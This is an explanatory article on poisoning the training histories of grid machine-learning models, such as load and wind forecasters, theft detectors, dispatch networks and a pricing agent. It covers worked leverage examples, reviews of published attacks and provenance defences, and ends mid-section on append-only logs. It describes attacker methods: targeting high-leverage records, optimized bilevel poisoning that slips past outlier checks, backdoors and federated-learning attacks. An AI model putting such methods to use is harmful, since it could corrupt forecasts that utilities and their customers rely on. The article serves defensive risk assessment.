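# Poisoning of training data for machine-learning models in electricity grids

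## Grid models, the data they learn from, and what poisoning is

Electric utilities and grid operators use machine-learning models to forecast demand, predict the output of wind and solar plants, locate faults and flag electricity theft. They train these models on years of stored measurements, meter readings and weather records, and retrain them as new data arrive. These stored records are the model's training history. Poisoning means changing the data, labels or model updates used in training so that the trained model errs. The poisoner need not be present when the harm occurs, because the utility itself trains the model on the false records, and the model then gives wrong answers to genuine inputs.

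### The models and how far operators rely on them

A load forecaster predicts electricity demand for the coming hours or days from past demand, the calendar and the weather. Operators use the forecast to decide which generators to start and how much reserve to hold, so a forecast that is too high wastes fuel and one that is too low can leave them short of power. Solar and wind forecasters predict power output from weather forecasts, and are trained on past weather paired with metered output.

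A theft detector flags customers whose meter readings suggest unpaid consumption. It usually learns from customers whom inspectors have labelled honest or dishonest. Most anomaly detectors need no labels. They learn a baseline, which is the range of normal behaviour in past data, and raise an alarm when new measurements fall outside it. Fault locators estimate which stretch of line has failed from the voltages and currents that sensors record during a short circuit.

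Some neural networks approximate dispatch optimization, the calculation that finds the cheapest generator settings within the limits of the lines. The exact calculation is slow, and a network trained on solved cases can return an approximate answer quickly. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator that manages 90% of the Texas load, lists this only as a possible future use. ERCOT already uses machine learning for forecasting. Two tools predict the charge of the state's batteries and the demand of large flexible loads, up to a week ahead with hourly updates, by averaging the predictions of seven kinds of model, such as random forests and gradient boosting.

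Forecasting is the one use with a long operational record. ISO New England, the regional grid operator, has used neural networks to forecast load for over 20 years, with an error goal of 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% from June to August (Zheng, *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, 2025). Hydro-Québec put deep neural networks into production for load forecasting in October 2023, after five years of research, according to the news outlet Verdict. In a survey on control-room software in *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), 48% of respondents used machine learning to forecast load and the output of small distributed generators. Between 5% and 9% used it for each of the other purposes, which included grid monitoring, risk assessment and emergencies. In an undated survey in L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*, the figure for demand forecasting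 was 62%, though a consultancy's sample probably leans towards companies interested in AI.

Adoption is more limited elsewhere. When six system operators from Australia, the United States and Europe shared their experiences in September 2024, most were still "exploring" machine learning in operational forecasting, according to the Australian operator AEMO. Verdantix's *Market Insight* finds that adoption is speeding up in forecasting and planning but remains limited in real-time autonomous control. In 2026, the International Energy Agency still judged deployment across the energy industry slow and fragmented, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Many operators therefore already depend on systems that a poisoned load history could affect. Most have yet to buy a dispatch network, so they can address the risk of poisoning before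 they do.

### The path of one reading

A feeder is a medium-voltage line that leaves a substation. To measure its load, instrument transformers scale down the line's current and voltage, and a relay or remote terminal unit converts them to a number, such as 8.4 megawatts. A technician with access to the cabinet can alter that number by changing a scaling factor, and anyone who controls the device's firmware can alter it too. The device sends the number to SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the control-room software that polls remote equipment and issues commands. Many older protocols on these links don't verify who sent a message, so an intruder on the link can replace the number in transit.

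SCADA passes the value to the data historian, a database that stores time-stamped measurements from control systems. Interface software writes the measurements to the historian. Administrators can correct or backfill old values, and so can anyone who steals an administrator's password. An export job then copies the history to the analysts' servers, where scripts average it to hourly values, fill gaps and join it with temperature, calendar and outage records. The result is a feature table with one row per hour and one column per model input. Data engineers can edit this table directly, and the suppliers of the joined records can change its contents through the data they send, without logging in. A training program reads the table and produces new model parameters. Whoever controls that program can drop rows, change their weight or replace the finished model file.

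A household meter sends its readings by a different route, over a radio or power-line network to a collection server and then to the meter database. There the utility checks the readings, fills in missing ones and corrects errors under rules known as validation, estimation and editing (VEE). A customer can tamper with the meter, an administrator of the collection server can alter readings in bulk, and estimation routinely adds values that no meter measured. If the readings are used to train a theft detector, the labels come from the inspection outcomes that investigators record.

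Large operators gather data from a wider range of sources. ERCOT archives meter data, telemetry and market records, including files from market participants and vendors. It describes much of the data its applications accumulate as incomplete, inconsistent and dispersed. It also notes that some data used for a new model may not have been considered sensitive before, and may need different protection once operational decisions depend on them. *Federated Learning for Smart Grid* (Zhang, Rath and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model on a central server needs a constant flow of data from privately owned solar plants and batteries. Federated learning avoids that transfer because participants keep their data and send only model updates to an aggregator, but this lets each participant influence the model directly.

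### One false temperature, four cases

Suppose a utility forecasts afternoon load from temperature alone, using records of four afternoons with temperatures of 20, 25, 30 and 35 °C and loads of 800, 900, 1,000 and 1,100 MW. A straight line with a slope of 20 MW per degree fits them exactly. If a true temperature of 35 °C then appears as 30 °C, the consequences depend on where the error occurs.

| Case | Where the false 30 °C stands | Fitted line | Forecast for a true 35 °C afternoon |
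|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Tomorrow's input to the forecaster | 20 MW per degree | 1,000 MW |
| False data injection, value not stored | Live control-room feed | 20 MW per degree | 1,100 MW |
| Poisoning | Training history | 25.5 MW per degree | 1,173 MW |
| Ordinary bad data | Training history, through a fault | 25.5 MW per degree | 1,173 MW |

Evasion changes the input of an already trained model while it runs. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) writes the result as ỹ = f(x + Δx), where f is the trained model, which the attack leaves unchanged, and Δx is the change to its input x. A false temperature can make the forecast 100 MW too low, but the error disappears once the model receives a correct temperature. Forecasters are exposed to evasion because their weather inputs often come from public sources. *Cyber Resilience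 Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) models an attacker who perturbs such inputs and can query the forecaster and see its outputs, but knows nothing else about it.

False data injection means sending false measurements into grid systems. If a substation's weather station reports 30 °C when the air is hotter, software that uses air temperature to calculate how much current a line can carry will allow too much. The load forecaster is unaffected unless it reads the same feed. The injection becomes poisoning once the historian stores the false value and a model is later trained on it.

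With the false value in the history, the refitted line overestimates the load on a true 35 °C afternoon by 73 MW. The same false value would lower the forecast if it entered as an input, but it raises the forecast as a training record because the history now pairs the highest load with a milder day. The error also lasts until someone finds the row and refits the model. Many utilities store the same weather feed that drives their daily forecast, so a single falsified value can serve as evasion when the forecast is made and as poisoning when the model is next retrained.

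A stuck data logger that repeats an earlier 30 °C reading produces the same row as an attacker would, and so the same fitted line. Ordinary bad data differ from poisoning in intent, which matters mainly because an attacker can choose which rows to spoil. In practice the attacker has to choose well, because three years of hourly records make 26,280 rows, and one wrong temperature among them barely moves the fit. Studies therefore state a poisoning rate, the share of training records, customers or participants that the attacker controls.

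### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker moves first and has a budget: a limit on how many records they can reach and on how far each can move before a check rejects it. Write D for the true history and B(D) for all the altered histories within that budget. The utility receives an altered history D′ and, unaware, fits its model f in the usual way, by choosing the parameters θ with the smallest training loss:

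θ(D′) = the θ that minimizes Σ loss(f(x; θ), y), summed over all records (x, y) in D′

The attacker looks ahead to that fit and picks the history that serves them best:

maximize G(θ(D′)) over all D′ in B(D)

G is the attacker's gain, measured on the fitted model. It might be the average forecast error, the excess forecast on hot afternoons, or the number of thefts that go unflagged. Suppose the budget in the four-afternoon history allows one temperature to be moved by 5 °C, and the gain is the excess forecast at 35 °C. There are eight possible moves. Recording the 35 °C afternoon as 30 °C raises the forecast by 73 MW, recording the 30 °C afternoon as 25 °C raises it by 16 MW, and recording the 20 °C afternoon as 25 °C raises it by 9 MW. The other five moves lower the forecast. Finding the best move here took eight refits. With thousands of records and a neural network, an exact search is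 infeasible, so attackers use approximations. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this two-level form for regression, where the attacker maximizes the mean squared error, and for classifiers.

*Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024), a short survey of attacks on grid models, uses a much simpler formula for both poisoning and evasion. The attacker maximizes L(θ, x + δ, y) over the perturbation δ, where L is the loss and θ stays fixed. This fits evasion, where the model isn't retrained, but it leaves out the defining step of poisoning, in which θ changes with δ. Agah and colleagues call adversarial training the most effective defence. In this method, the utility adds perturbed examples during training and minimizes the loss under the worst perturbation.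 Their formula for it chooses θ against a perturbed input, but gives no assurance about historical data that someone corrupted before training began.

### Error measures

Grid studies mostly report damage using four measures. MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, is the average size of the forecast error as a percentage of the actual load. RMSE, the root mean square error, is the square root of the average squared error. It gives large errors more weight and is in megawatts for a load forecast. The detection rate is the share of real thefts, attacks or faults that a detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest customers or normal events that it flags.

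All four are averages, so an attack that targets a few important hours can have little effect on them. A 10% error confined to the 50 most critical hours of a year adds less than 0.06 percentage points to the annual MAPE. MAPE and RMSE also drop the sign of the error, so they don't distinguish a forecaster that errs in both directions from one that always forecasts too high.

### Attackers by aim, knowledge and access

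An attacker may just want to make the model perform badly. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning (NISTAML.013) and note that ordinary performance monitoring usually catches it because the metrics fall sharply. An attacker with a financial or physical purpose will more likely want to bias the model's output in a particular direction. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates upward and downward bias in a regression forecaster by raising or lowering a randomly chosen share of past load values by a set percentage. Raising the values leads to overestimated load and economic loss, while lowering them imitates an attacker who wants to cause blackouts.

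Directed bias does not fit neatly into the NIST scheme, whose classes were developed largely for classifiers. Targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) changes the prediction on a small number of chosen samples, which would suit an electricity thief who wants one household to escape detection. Poisoning that makes a forecast 5% too high at every hour affects all samples, as an availability attack does, but it also produces the specific output the attacker wants, which is how NIST identifies an integrity violation. For a forecasting model, stating the direction of the bias and the affected hours is clearer than picking a class.

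The remaining aim is a backdoor, which is behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger (NISTAML.023, or NISTAML.021 if the attacker leaves the labels unchanged). Unlike other poisoning, a backdoor also requires someone to place the trigger in live data later. These numbers are best cited from the section headings, because NIST's online record for Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on a page of the index.

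Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model and its settings. Few outsiders know this much, but a contractor who built the forecaster might, and testing against such an attacker shows the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, except perhaps the model's answers to queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. They might, for instance, have data from a similar utility, which they can use to build a substitute model and try out their changes. Some poisoning needs no knowledge at all. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) tests detectors of attacks on power systems, and its training-time attack flips 5, 10 or 20% of the labels at random. Vassilev and colleagues note that such blind flipping may have to alter a large share of the records to do serious harm.

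The attacks a person can carry out depend on what they have access to. A customer with a doctored meter controls a few training records but not the labels, which come from inspectors. A corrupt inspector controls only the labels. A historian administrator can rewrite years of measurements, and a supplier of training software can alter the code without changing any records. NIST treats control of the training data, the labels, the code and the model as separate capabilities. In federated learning, every participant has some control of the model. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between Byzantine attackers, who send arbitrary updates to ruin the joint model, and attackers who plant a backdoor in it.

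One poisoning attack relevant to grids requires patience more than privileged access. Detectors of attacks on industrial control systems often need retraining on recent plant data, because sensor signals drift as equipment ages. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can feed a detector signals from corrupted sensors during retraining, so that it later accepts the real attack as normal.

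### What researchers have attacked, and what has happened in the field

Agah and colleagues group published poisoning attacks on grid models by target. In forecasting, they cite Liang, He and Chen, who altered training loads, temperatures or both and showed that each change misled a load forecaster even with attack detectors in place. In grid operation, Gunn and colleagues poisoned a software agent that sets energy prices, which could make it stop learning, lose money or raise peak demand. Researchers have also poisoned security tools, including theft detectors, smart-meter anomaly detectors and a classifier of events in distribution-grid measurements.

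The survey's main claim is that researchers have studied poisoning much less than evasion because they assume that training is secure. That reason is plausible, but the survey offers little evidence for the size of the gap, since it describes no search method and discusses nine grid works on evasion and eight on poisoning. Its observation that fewer of the poisoning papers offer new defences matters more to a utility. The survey also separates poisoning from false data injection by reserving "poisoning" for machine-learning work that computes perturbations. This distinction is less useful because it excludes randomly flipped labels, which also poison a detector.

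No poisoning of a grid training set has been publicly confirmed. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training, and the documented cases they list are all outside the energy sector. In 2016, users of Microsoft's Tay chatbot corrupted it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour. On VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious files, someone submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family until the service misclassified it. All three systems learned continuously from data supplied by strangers. A load forecaster retrained on historian data is harder for a stranger to reach, but a theft detector that learns from customers' own meters is more like these three systems.

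*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* mentions a 2018 event at a load-forecasting service provider among the reasons for concern about cyberattacks on power systems. A cyberattack on a forecasting company would show that such firms are targets, but it would not establish poisoning, which requires someone to have changed the data used to train a model.

The absence of recorded cases is only modestly reassuring, because utilities can miss bad data that nobody is trying to hide. When ERCOT analysed anomalies in its real-time market prices, it found that erroneous inputs to the dispatch software caused most of them. Its rule-based checks were slow and prone to error, and some issues could go unnoticed for more than six months.

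## Estimating how far corrupted history can bend forecasts and dispatch

A utility can estimate how much a poisoned history would harm its forecasts by altering a copy of its historical data. An analyst sets aside a period of trusted records, alters part of the remaining history and retrains the model as the utility normally would. The analyst then compares the retrained model's errors on the trusted period with those of a model trained on the same history without the alteration. The difference is the damage that this particular alteration would do.

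The trusted period must stay clean, because a poisoned model can look accurate if the test loads carry the same bias. Retraining should include every step that uses the historical data, such as choosing the model's settings, since a real attack would affect those steps too. Random alterations change different rows each time, so the analyst should repeat the test with new random alterations and report how much the results vary.

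### Leverage in a history of five records

Suppose a history contains five afternoons with temperatures of 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 °C and loads of 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 MW. A least-squares line, the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, fits them exactly. Its slope is 2 MW per degree, and its forecast for 35 °C is 130 MW. An attacker then lowers the last load by 20%, to 104 MW. The refitted slope is 0.96 MW per degree, and the forecast for 35 °C falls to 114.4 MW, 12% below the true load.

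The effect depends on the record's temperature as well as on the size of the change. If the attacker changes the load of record i by Δ, the forecast at temperature T changes by

[1/n + (T − T̄)(Tᵢ − T̄)/S] × Δ

where n is the number of records, Tᵢ is the record's temperature, T̄ is the mean temperature and S is the sum of the squared distances from that mean. In this history n is 5, T̄ is 25 °C and S is 250. For the last record the bracket equals 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so a cut of 26 MW lowers the 35 °C forecast by 15.6 MW. Statisticians call this 0.6 the record's leverage: the fraction of a change in its load that passes into the model's fitted value for the same record. Leverage is highest at the edges of the temperature range, where few other records hold the line in place.

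| Load cut by 20% | Change in that load | Forecast for 35 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 15 °C afternoon | −18 MW | 133.6 MW |
| 20 °C afternoon | −20 MW | 130.0 MW |
| 25 °C afternoon | −22 MW | 125.6 MW |
| 30 °C afternoon | −24 MW | 120.4 MW |
| 35 °C afternoon | −26 MW | 114.4 MW |

High leverage also helps to hide the alteration. The poisoned line passes 10.4 MW above the false load at 35 °C and 10.4 MW below the genuine load at 30 °C, so an analyst looking for the record farthest from the line would have no reason to suspect the false record more than the genuine one. The MAPE would also understate the damage, since it is 6.2% over the five true afternoons, about half the error on the hottest one.

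Each record affects the forecast less when the history is longer. With 100 copies of each afternoon, one false load would lower the 35 °C forecast by only 0.16 MW. To lower it by 15.6 MW again, the attacker would have to cut all 100 of the 35 °C loads, a poisoning rate of 20%. If they cut 100 randomly chosen loads by 20% instead, the forecast would fall by only about 5.2 MW, a third as much, even though the poisoning rate and the size of each cut are the same.

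### Random alterations of a load history

Most published tests alter rows at random. In an early example, *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, Luo, Hong and Fang (2018) took hourly loads and temperatures from the public Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012 (GEFCom2012) dataset and multiplied historical loads by random factors. They then trained a neural network and three kinds of regression model to forecast load one year ahead. Support vector regression, which ignores small errors and limits the influence of large ones, was the most robust, closely followed by multiple linear regression. Fuzzy interaction regression was the least robust. None of the four models gave satisfactory forecasts once the alterations were large.

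In a later study, *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022) used the same data and reported detailed error figures. They trained models on data from 2005 and 2006 and tested them on unaltered loads from 2007. They mainly aimed to develop a more robust forecaster, but they also tested ordinary linear regression on the total load of all 20 zones, with the hour, weekday, month, temperature and a long-term trend as inputs. The table shows some of the linear model's results, with the expected bias calculated from the other two columns.

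| Share of loads altered | Average change | Expected bias in the forecast | MAPE on clean 2007 loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 5.22% |
| 5% | +50% | +2.5% | 5.31% |
| 5% | +200% | +10% | 9.96% |
| 40% | −20% | −8% | 9.90% |
| 40% | −60% | −24% | 24.59% |
| 70% | +50% | +35% | 32.52% |
| All | +2.5% | +2.5% | 5.09% |
| All | +15% | +15% | 12.80% |

A least-squares forecast is a weighted sum of the historical loads, so its expected bias is the share of loads altered multiplied by the average change. If an attacker cuts a random 40% of the loads by 20%, the loads fall by 8% on average, and so do the forecasts. Once this bias is larger than the model's ordinary error, it largely determines the MAPE. The rule also works on New England data. When the same researchers cut 70% of the region's loads by an average of 30%, the expected bias was −21%, and linear regression had a MAPE of 19.1%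 on the region's total load. A utility with a linear forecaster can therefore estimate the effect of random tampering without retraining the model.

The support vector model started with a higher MAPE than linear regression, at 6.31%. It still did worse when 40% of loads were reduced by 20%, with a MAPE of 10.76%, but did much better when they were reduced by 60%, at 16.00%. Its robustness therefore helps mainly against large alterations, which are also the easiest to notice.

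The row with a 2.5% increase in all loads is the most worrying for anyone who approves retrained models, because the poisoned model had a slightly lower error than the clean one. The clean model probably forecast 2007 a little too low, so the false increase happened to correct it. A utility that accepts any new model with a lower MAPE would have accepted the poisoned one.

### Alterations chosen to do the most damage

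An attacker has to search to find the most damaging rows. In *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, Liang, He and Chen (2019) made this search fast for linear regression by deriving a formula that estimates the new model after each round of changes, without retraining it. Their program used simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse step to avoid getting stuck. They then used the result to construct an attack on other models, including a neural network. In tests on GEFCom2012 data, the attack worked despite outlier detection.

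The formula for the five-record example shows why such a shortcut is possible. In a linear model with many inputs, changing the load in record i by Δ changes the parameters by (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢΔ, where X is the table of inputs and xᵢ contains the inputs of record i. The matrix (XᵀX)⁻¹ depends only on the inputs, so an attacker who alters just the loads needs to compute it once. Changing the temperatures also changes the matrix, which makes the search harder.

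*Bi-level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data* (Billah, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) reports the most dramatic figure in this literature, a change of up to 287% in one prediction at 10% poisoning. The models were three kinds of linear regression, trained on a public dataset of ten-minute readings from a single low-energy house. The attacker alters readings on their way to the server and also adds optimized false records to the training set. The 287% figure is for one reading of 580 watt-hours, which the clean model predicted as 579.96. At 1% poisoning, the reported change ranges from 23% to 44%, depending on the type of regression.

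The figures above 4% poisoning look calculated rather than measured, so they should not serve as a damage estimate. In all three columns of the results table, each figure from 5% to 10% equals, to within rounding, the figure at 4% plus the figure for a poisoning rate four percentage points lower. For lasso regression, for example, the change at 10% is 287.96%, the sum of 118.17% at 4% and 169.79% at 6%. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. Even the lower figures concern a single reading, so they cannot show the typical error.

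### Wind power forecasts

Wind power forecasting models learn how weather relates to metered output, so an attacker can corrupt either kind of data. Zhang, Lin and Wang (2020), in *Robustness of Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting against False Data Injection Attacks*, compared the two kinds of corruption on data from ten wind farms in the 2014 forecasting competition. They tested three models that predict a single value and three that make probabilistic forecasts. Their program corrupted a random share of the training data, retrained and tuned the model, and measured its error on a test set, repeating these steps until the average error settled.

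The simulated attacker constructs false values that can pass a least-squares anomaly check. The check fits a linear model and flags records far from it, so the attacker adds only patterns that the model can reproduce. In the five-record history, for example, cutting every load by 20% leaves the points on a perfect line, with a slope of 1.6 instead of 2, so the check flags no records.

With 18 months of training data, corrupting all the wind-power records raised the average RMSE of the three single-value models by 25%. Support vector machines and neural networks were less affected than nonlinear regression. In the probability models, corrupting all the values of the main wind-speed input raised the error by only 0.2% to 2.6%, compared with 26% to 39% for false power records, so protecting the metered output should come first.

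Two of the paper's other conclusions need qualification. It ranks a nearest-neighbour method as the most robust of the probability models. That method had the lowest error under the full attack, but the simplest model, quantile regression, had the smallest increase in error, though its error was higher throughout. The paper also recommends longer training histories, but under the full attack, the average RMSE was almost the same with 10, 14 or 18 months of data. It was clearly worse only with six, possibly because six months misses too much of the yearly cycle.

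### Deep and pretrained models

These forecasting experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and mostly use regression, support vector machines or ordinary neural networks, so their error figures cannot be used to predict how a current deep network would respond. A large network can memorize unusual records, so false values might distort its forecasts only under conditions similar to those in the false records. It might just as well learn a false pattern that a linear model could not represent. A utility that forecasts with a deep network can find out only by retraining it on altered copies of the utility's own historical data.

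Pretrained time-series models complicate the test further. Their developers train them on large datasets from many sources, so a utility can use one without training it on local data. The utility's recent loads then serve only as input, so falsifying them is evasion rather than poisoning, and older records have no effect. If the utility fine-tunes the model on its own history, an attacker can again poison the model through that history. The analyst should therefore test the model with and without fine-tuning. Neither test would reveal poisoning in the developer's training data.

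### What a biased forecast costs

A shortage of power can cost far more than a surplus of the same size. Suppose an operator schedules enough generation to cover the forecast plus 10 MW of reserve. On a 35 °C afternoon in the five-record example, the poisoned forecast of 114.4 MW leaves the operator with 124.4 MW of generation, 5.6 MW less than the 130 MW load. If no other plant can start in time, the operator must import power at short notice or disconnect customers. A forecast that was 15.6 MW too high would instead leave that much generation running unnecessarily. If idle generation costs $20 per MW each hour and an unserved megawatt-hour costs customers $5,000, the over-forecast costs $312 an hour and the under-forecast costs $28,000.

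Biased forecasts also affect investment. Luo and colleagues note in the 2022 study that inflated load histories can lead a power company to build unnecessary plants and lines, while deflated histories can leave it short of capacity years later. Retraining the model would correct the next forecast but not undo a construction decision.

The available estimates of system-wide costs come from studies of evasion. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* (2022) simulates the Texas system and finds that a 5% attack on the load-forecasting model raises generation costs by about $200 million, or roughly 17%, in one quarter. The 5% is the strength of the attack, which may differ from the resulting forecast error. The added cost varied widely over the day, and in some hours the attack saved money. Poisoning that produced the same wrong forecasts would have the same effect on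 dispatch, because the operator responds to the forecast regardless of what caused the error.

An attacker may not need to know much about the grid to cause such costs. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen and Tan (2019) changed only the temperatures that a forecaster received from online weather services. Their attack could push the forecasts in either direction and damage operations, and it required no knowledge of the forecasting model or the power system.

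An attack that maximizes forecast error may not maximize cost. An error of 100 MW may be harmless on a mild night with many idle generators and expensive on a hot evening with none. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* examines this for demand response, in which customers shift their consumption to cheaper hours. The harm depended on the direction of the data changes as well as their size. The paper therefore recommends that attack studies account for how sensitive the schedule is to each change. In the two-level formula for poisoning, the attacker's gain G would then be the operating cost rather than the forecast error.

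The same approach applies to inertia forecasts. Inertia is the energy stored in spinning generators, which slows the change in frequency when a large plant fails. Operators of grids with a lot of wind and solar power may forecast it a day ahead to decide which conventional generators to run. If the forecast is too low, they run extra plants, and if it is too high, the grid has less protection against frequency changes. An attacker who wants to raise costs would look for hours when a small false change in predicted inertia forces the operator to start another generator. An exposure test should therefore run the altered forecasts through the scheduling software and compare the resulting costs.

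### Poisoned dispatch networks

When a neural network approximates dispatch optimization, its errors become errors in the generator settings. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, poisoned three such networks. The networks learn from examples that pair the load at each point in the grid with the cheapest generator settings, as calculated by an exact solver. The researchers produced 200 examples for a test grid with 200 buses (connection points for lines, generators and loads). They then changed the loads by up to 75%, in the directions that most increased the network's error, to try to make it schedule too much generation.

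The three networks handle physical limits differently. During training, the penalty method penalises settings that break a limit. DC3 predicts part of the solution, calculates the rest and then moves the result step by step towards the range the limits permit. LOOP-LC maps every prediction into that range. The researchers measured the optimality gap, which is the average difference from the best solution as a fraction of that solution, and the feasibility gap, which is the average distance to the nearest permitted solution.

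| Network | Optimality gap, clean | Optimality gap, poisoned | Feasibility gap, clean | Feasibility gap, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty method | 0.11 | 2.20 | 0.06 | 29.95 |
| DC3 | 0.02 | 2.77 | 0.10 | 33.26 |
| LOOP-LC | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

DC3 was the most accurate network on clean data but the least accurate after poisoning. LOOP-LC enforced the limits, so its schedules stayed feasible under attack, but they became more expensive as its optimality gap almost tripled.

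The experiment shows that severe corruption is harmful, but not how exposed a real operator would be. Agah, Li and Mohammadi chose the 75% bound because they expected operators to notice loads that had doubled or fallen to zero. They considered smaller changes hard to detect because most values in their dataset were well below 1. But a control-room engineer would probably notice a substation load 75% above normal, whatever the units. The attack also assumes detailed knowledge of the dataset and a rough idea of the network. Like the formula in the 2024 survey by Agah and colleagues, it does not optimize the changes for their effect after retraining. Without a comparison to random changes of the same size, the results don't show how much of the damage came from the attacker's skill.

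This kind of poisoning is also easy to detect. The experiment's simplified grid model has no line losses, so total generation must equal total load in every example. If an attacker raises the loads but leaves the generator settings alone, the two totals will normally differ. An operator can check this by simple addition, and can also re-solve a sample of the cases with the exact solver.

### A poisoned pricing agent

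Some models produce their own training history as they operate. In *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-Driven Energy Pricing*, Gunn, Jang and colleagues (2022) studied a software agent that sets electricity prices for microgrids, which are small local networks with their own generation and storage. The agent learns by trying a set of prices, receiving data on how the microgrids respond and estimating which change in its pricing would improve the result. It then adjusts its pricing in the direction of this estimate, called the gradient.

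The attacker compromises some of the microgrid controllers and alters the data they return to reverse the agent's gradient estimate. A few large false values can be enough because the agent averages the contributions. If nine controllers each contribute +1 and a tenth contributes −10, the average is −0.1 and the agent updates in the wrong direction. Small alterations from a small fraction of the controllers significantly slowed the agent's learning, and larger ones made it run at a loss. Customers with their own generation paid more for energy and used their batteries less.

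The tenth controller in this example has the same kind of influence as the 35 °C record in the load history. Gunn and colleagues base their defence on this influence. Before the agent learns from the data, the defence removes the sequences with the largest influence on the gradient. However, an unusual but genuine response, such as customers cutting demand during a heatwave, could also have a large influence.

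### Choosing a realistic test

Testing a forecast against corrupted data requires a rule for altering the data. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, lists scaling, ramps, pulses, smooth curves and random changes among the common templates. *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method* (Jiao, Tang and colleagues, 2019) gives formulas for two of them. In a random attack, each chosen load y becomes (1 + s/100)y, where s is drawn from a normal distribution. In a ramping attack, the false increase grows steadily until the middle of a chosen period and then shrinks again. A 24-hour ramp that grows by one percentage point an hour peaks at 12% without a sudden jump. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only these two templates and only a linear model.

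Random multipliers are easy to simulate but often crude. In one 2022 test by Luo and colleagues, the attacker alters 70% of the loads by an average of +50%, with a standard deviation of 150 percentage points. About 16% of the altered loads would be negative, and even the simplest range check would reject negative demand for a whole region. Milder random changes would still make the load jump from hour to hour. The researchers recognize that real attacks may look different and recommend further work on slowly growing bias, false weather and calendar data, and attacks on peak periods.

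Optimized attacks have the opposite weakness, because they usually assume that the attacker knows the data and the model. This assumption is somewhat plausible for load forecasting, since New England's hourly loads and the linear model in the GEFCom2012 tests are both public. An outsider could use them to build a substitute forecaster and find which hours have the most leverage. The attacker would still need a way to change those hours in the utility's own records, which is probably harder.

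The analyst can test random and optimized changes to the training data under the same limits on the number of rows altered and the size of each change. Random changes show what careless tampering would do, and optimized changes approximate the worst case. Each altered copy should first pass through the utility's normal data checks, so that the test measures only the damage from records that would reach the model. The results should include the average signed error for peak hours as well as the annual MAPE.

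The pattern of changes should match the attacker's access. Someone who controls the meter feed for one zone cannot rewrite 40% of a region's hourly totals at will, but can alter every hour slightly. If that zone carries 5% of the region's load, doubling its readings raises every total by about 5%. In the 2022 tests, raising all the loads by an average of 5% increased the MAPE of linear regression only from 5.22% to 5.75%, even though it would have made the forecasts about 5% higher all year.

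## Recording where training data came from and who could change it

Damage tests show how altered records could affect a forecast, but not whether anyone has altered the historical data a utility uses. A false load of 8.3 MW looks just like a genuine one, so the utility needs a provenance record to tell them apart, showing where each value came from, what happened to it before it reached the model and who was responsible.

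### What the record must hold

The record for a series, such as the hourly load of one feeder, begins with the device that measured it. The record should give the device's firmware version and scaling factor, with the dates of any changes. A technician who changes the scaling factor alters every later reading, and an analyst who searches only for edited values will find none.

Each value needs one time stamp for when it was measured and another for when the database stored it. The two normally differ by seconds. If the database stored a load for March 3 on June 20, someone wrote or rewrote it late, and a reviewer can ask why. With both time stamps, an analyst can also reconstruct the history as it stood on any earlier date.

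The record should keep the raw value permanently. Each correction should be added as a new entry, with its author and reason, or with the version of the script if a program made it. The record for one hour can therefore contain a raw reading, an automatic estimate and a later manual correction. An export that keeps only the latest value discards the history an investigator would need.

Every training run also needs a frozen copy of the exact table that the program read and a record of the export and training software versions. Data historians accept late data and corrections, so the same query can return different values a week later. Without the frozen copy, nobody can repeat the training or tell whether a particular false value was in the training data. The copy takes up little storage, about 4 MB for three years of hourly records with 20 columns.

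### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit code from a file of any size. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. A utility that keeps the hash of its frozen copy of the training data can recompute it later to see whether the file has changed. The hash does not show who changed the file, and it is useless if an intruder can also replace the stored hash. Harmless differences, such as 8.4 becoming 8.40, also change the hash, so the export script should apply a consistent number format before the hash is computed.

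A digital signature ties the hash to a person or device. The signer combines the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that the data have not changed since the key holder signed them, but not that they were true. If a relay with a doctored scaling factor measures 8.4 MW as 6.7 MW and signs the result, the false value will pass every later signature check.

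An append-only log accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. To make a violation visible, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

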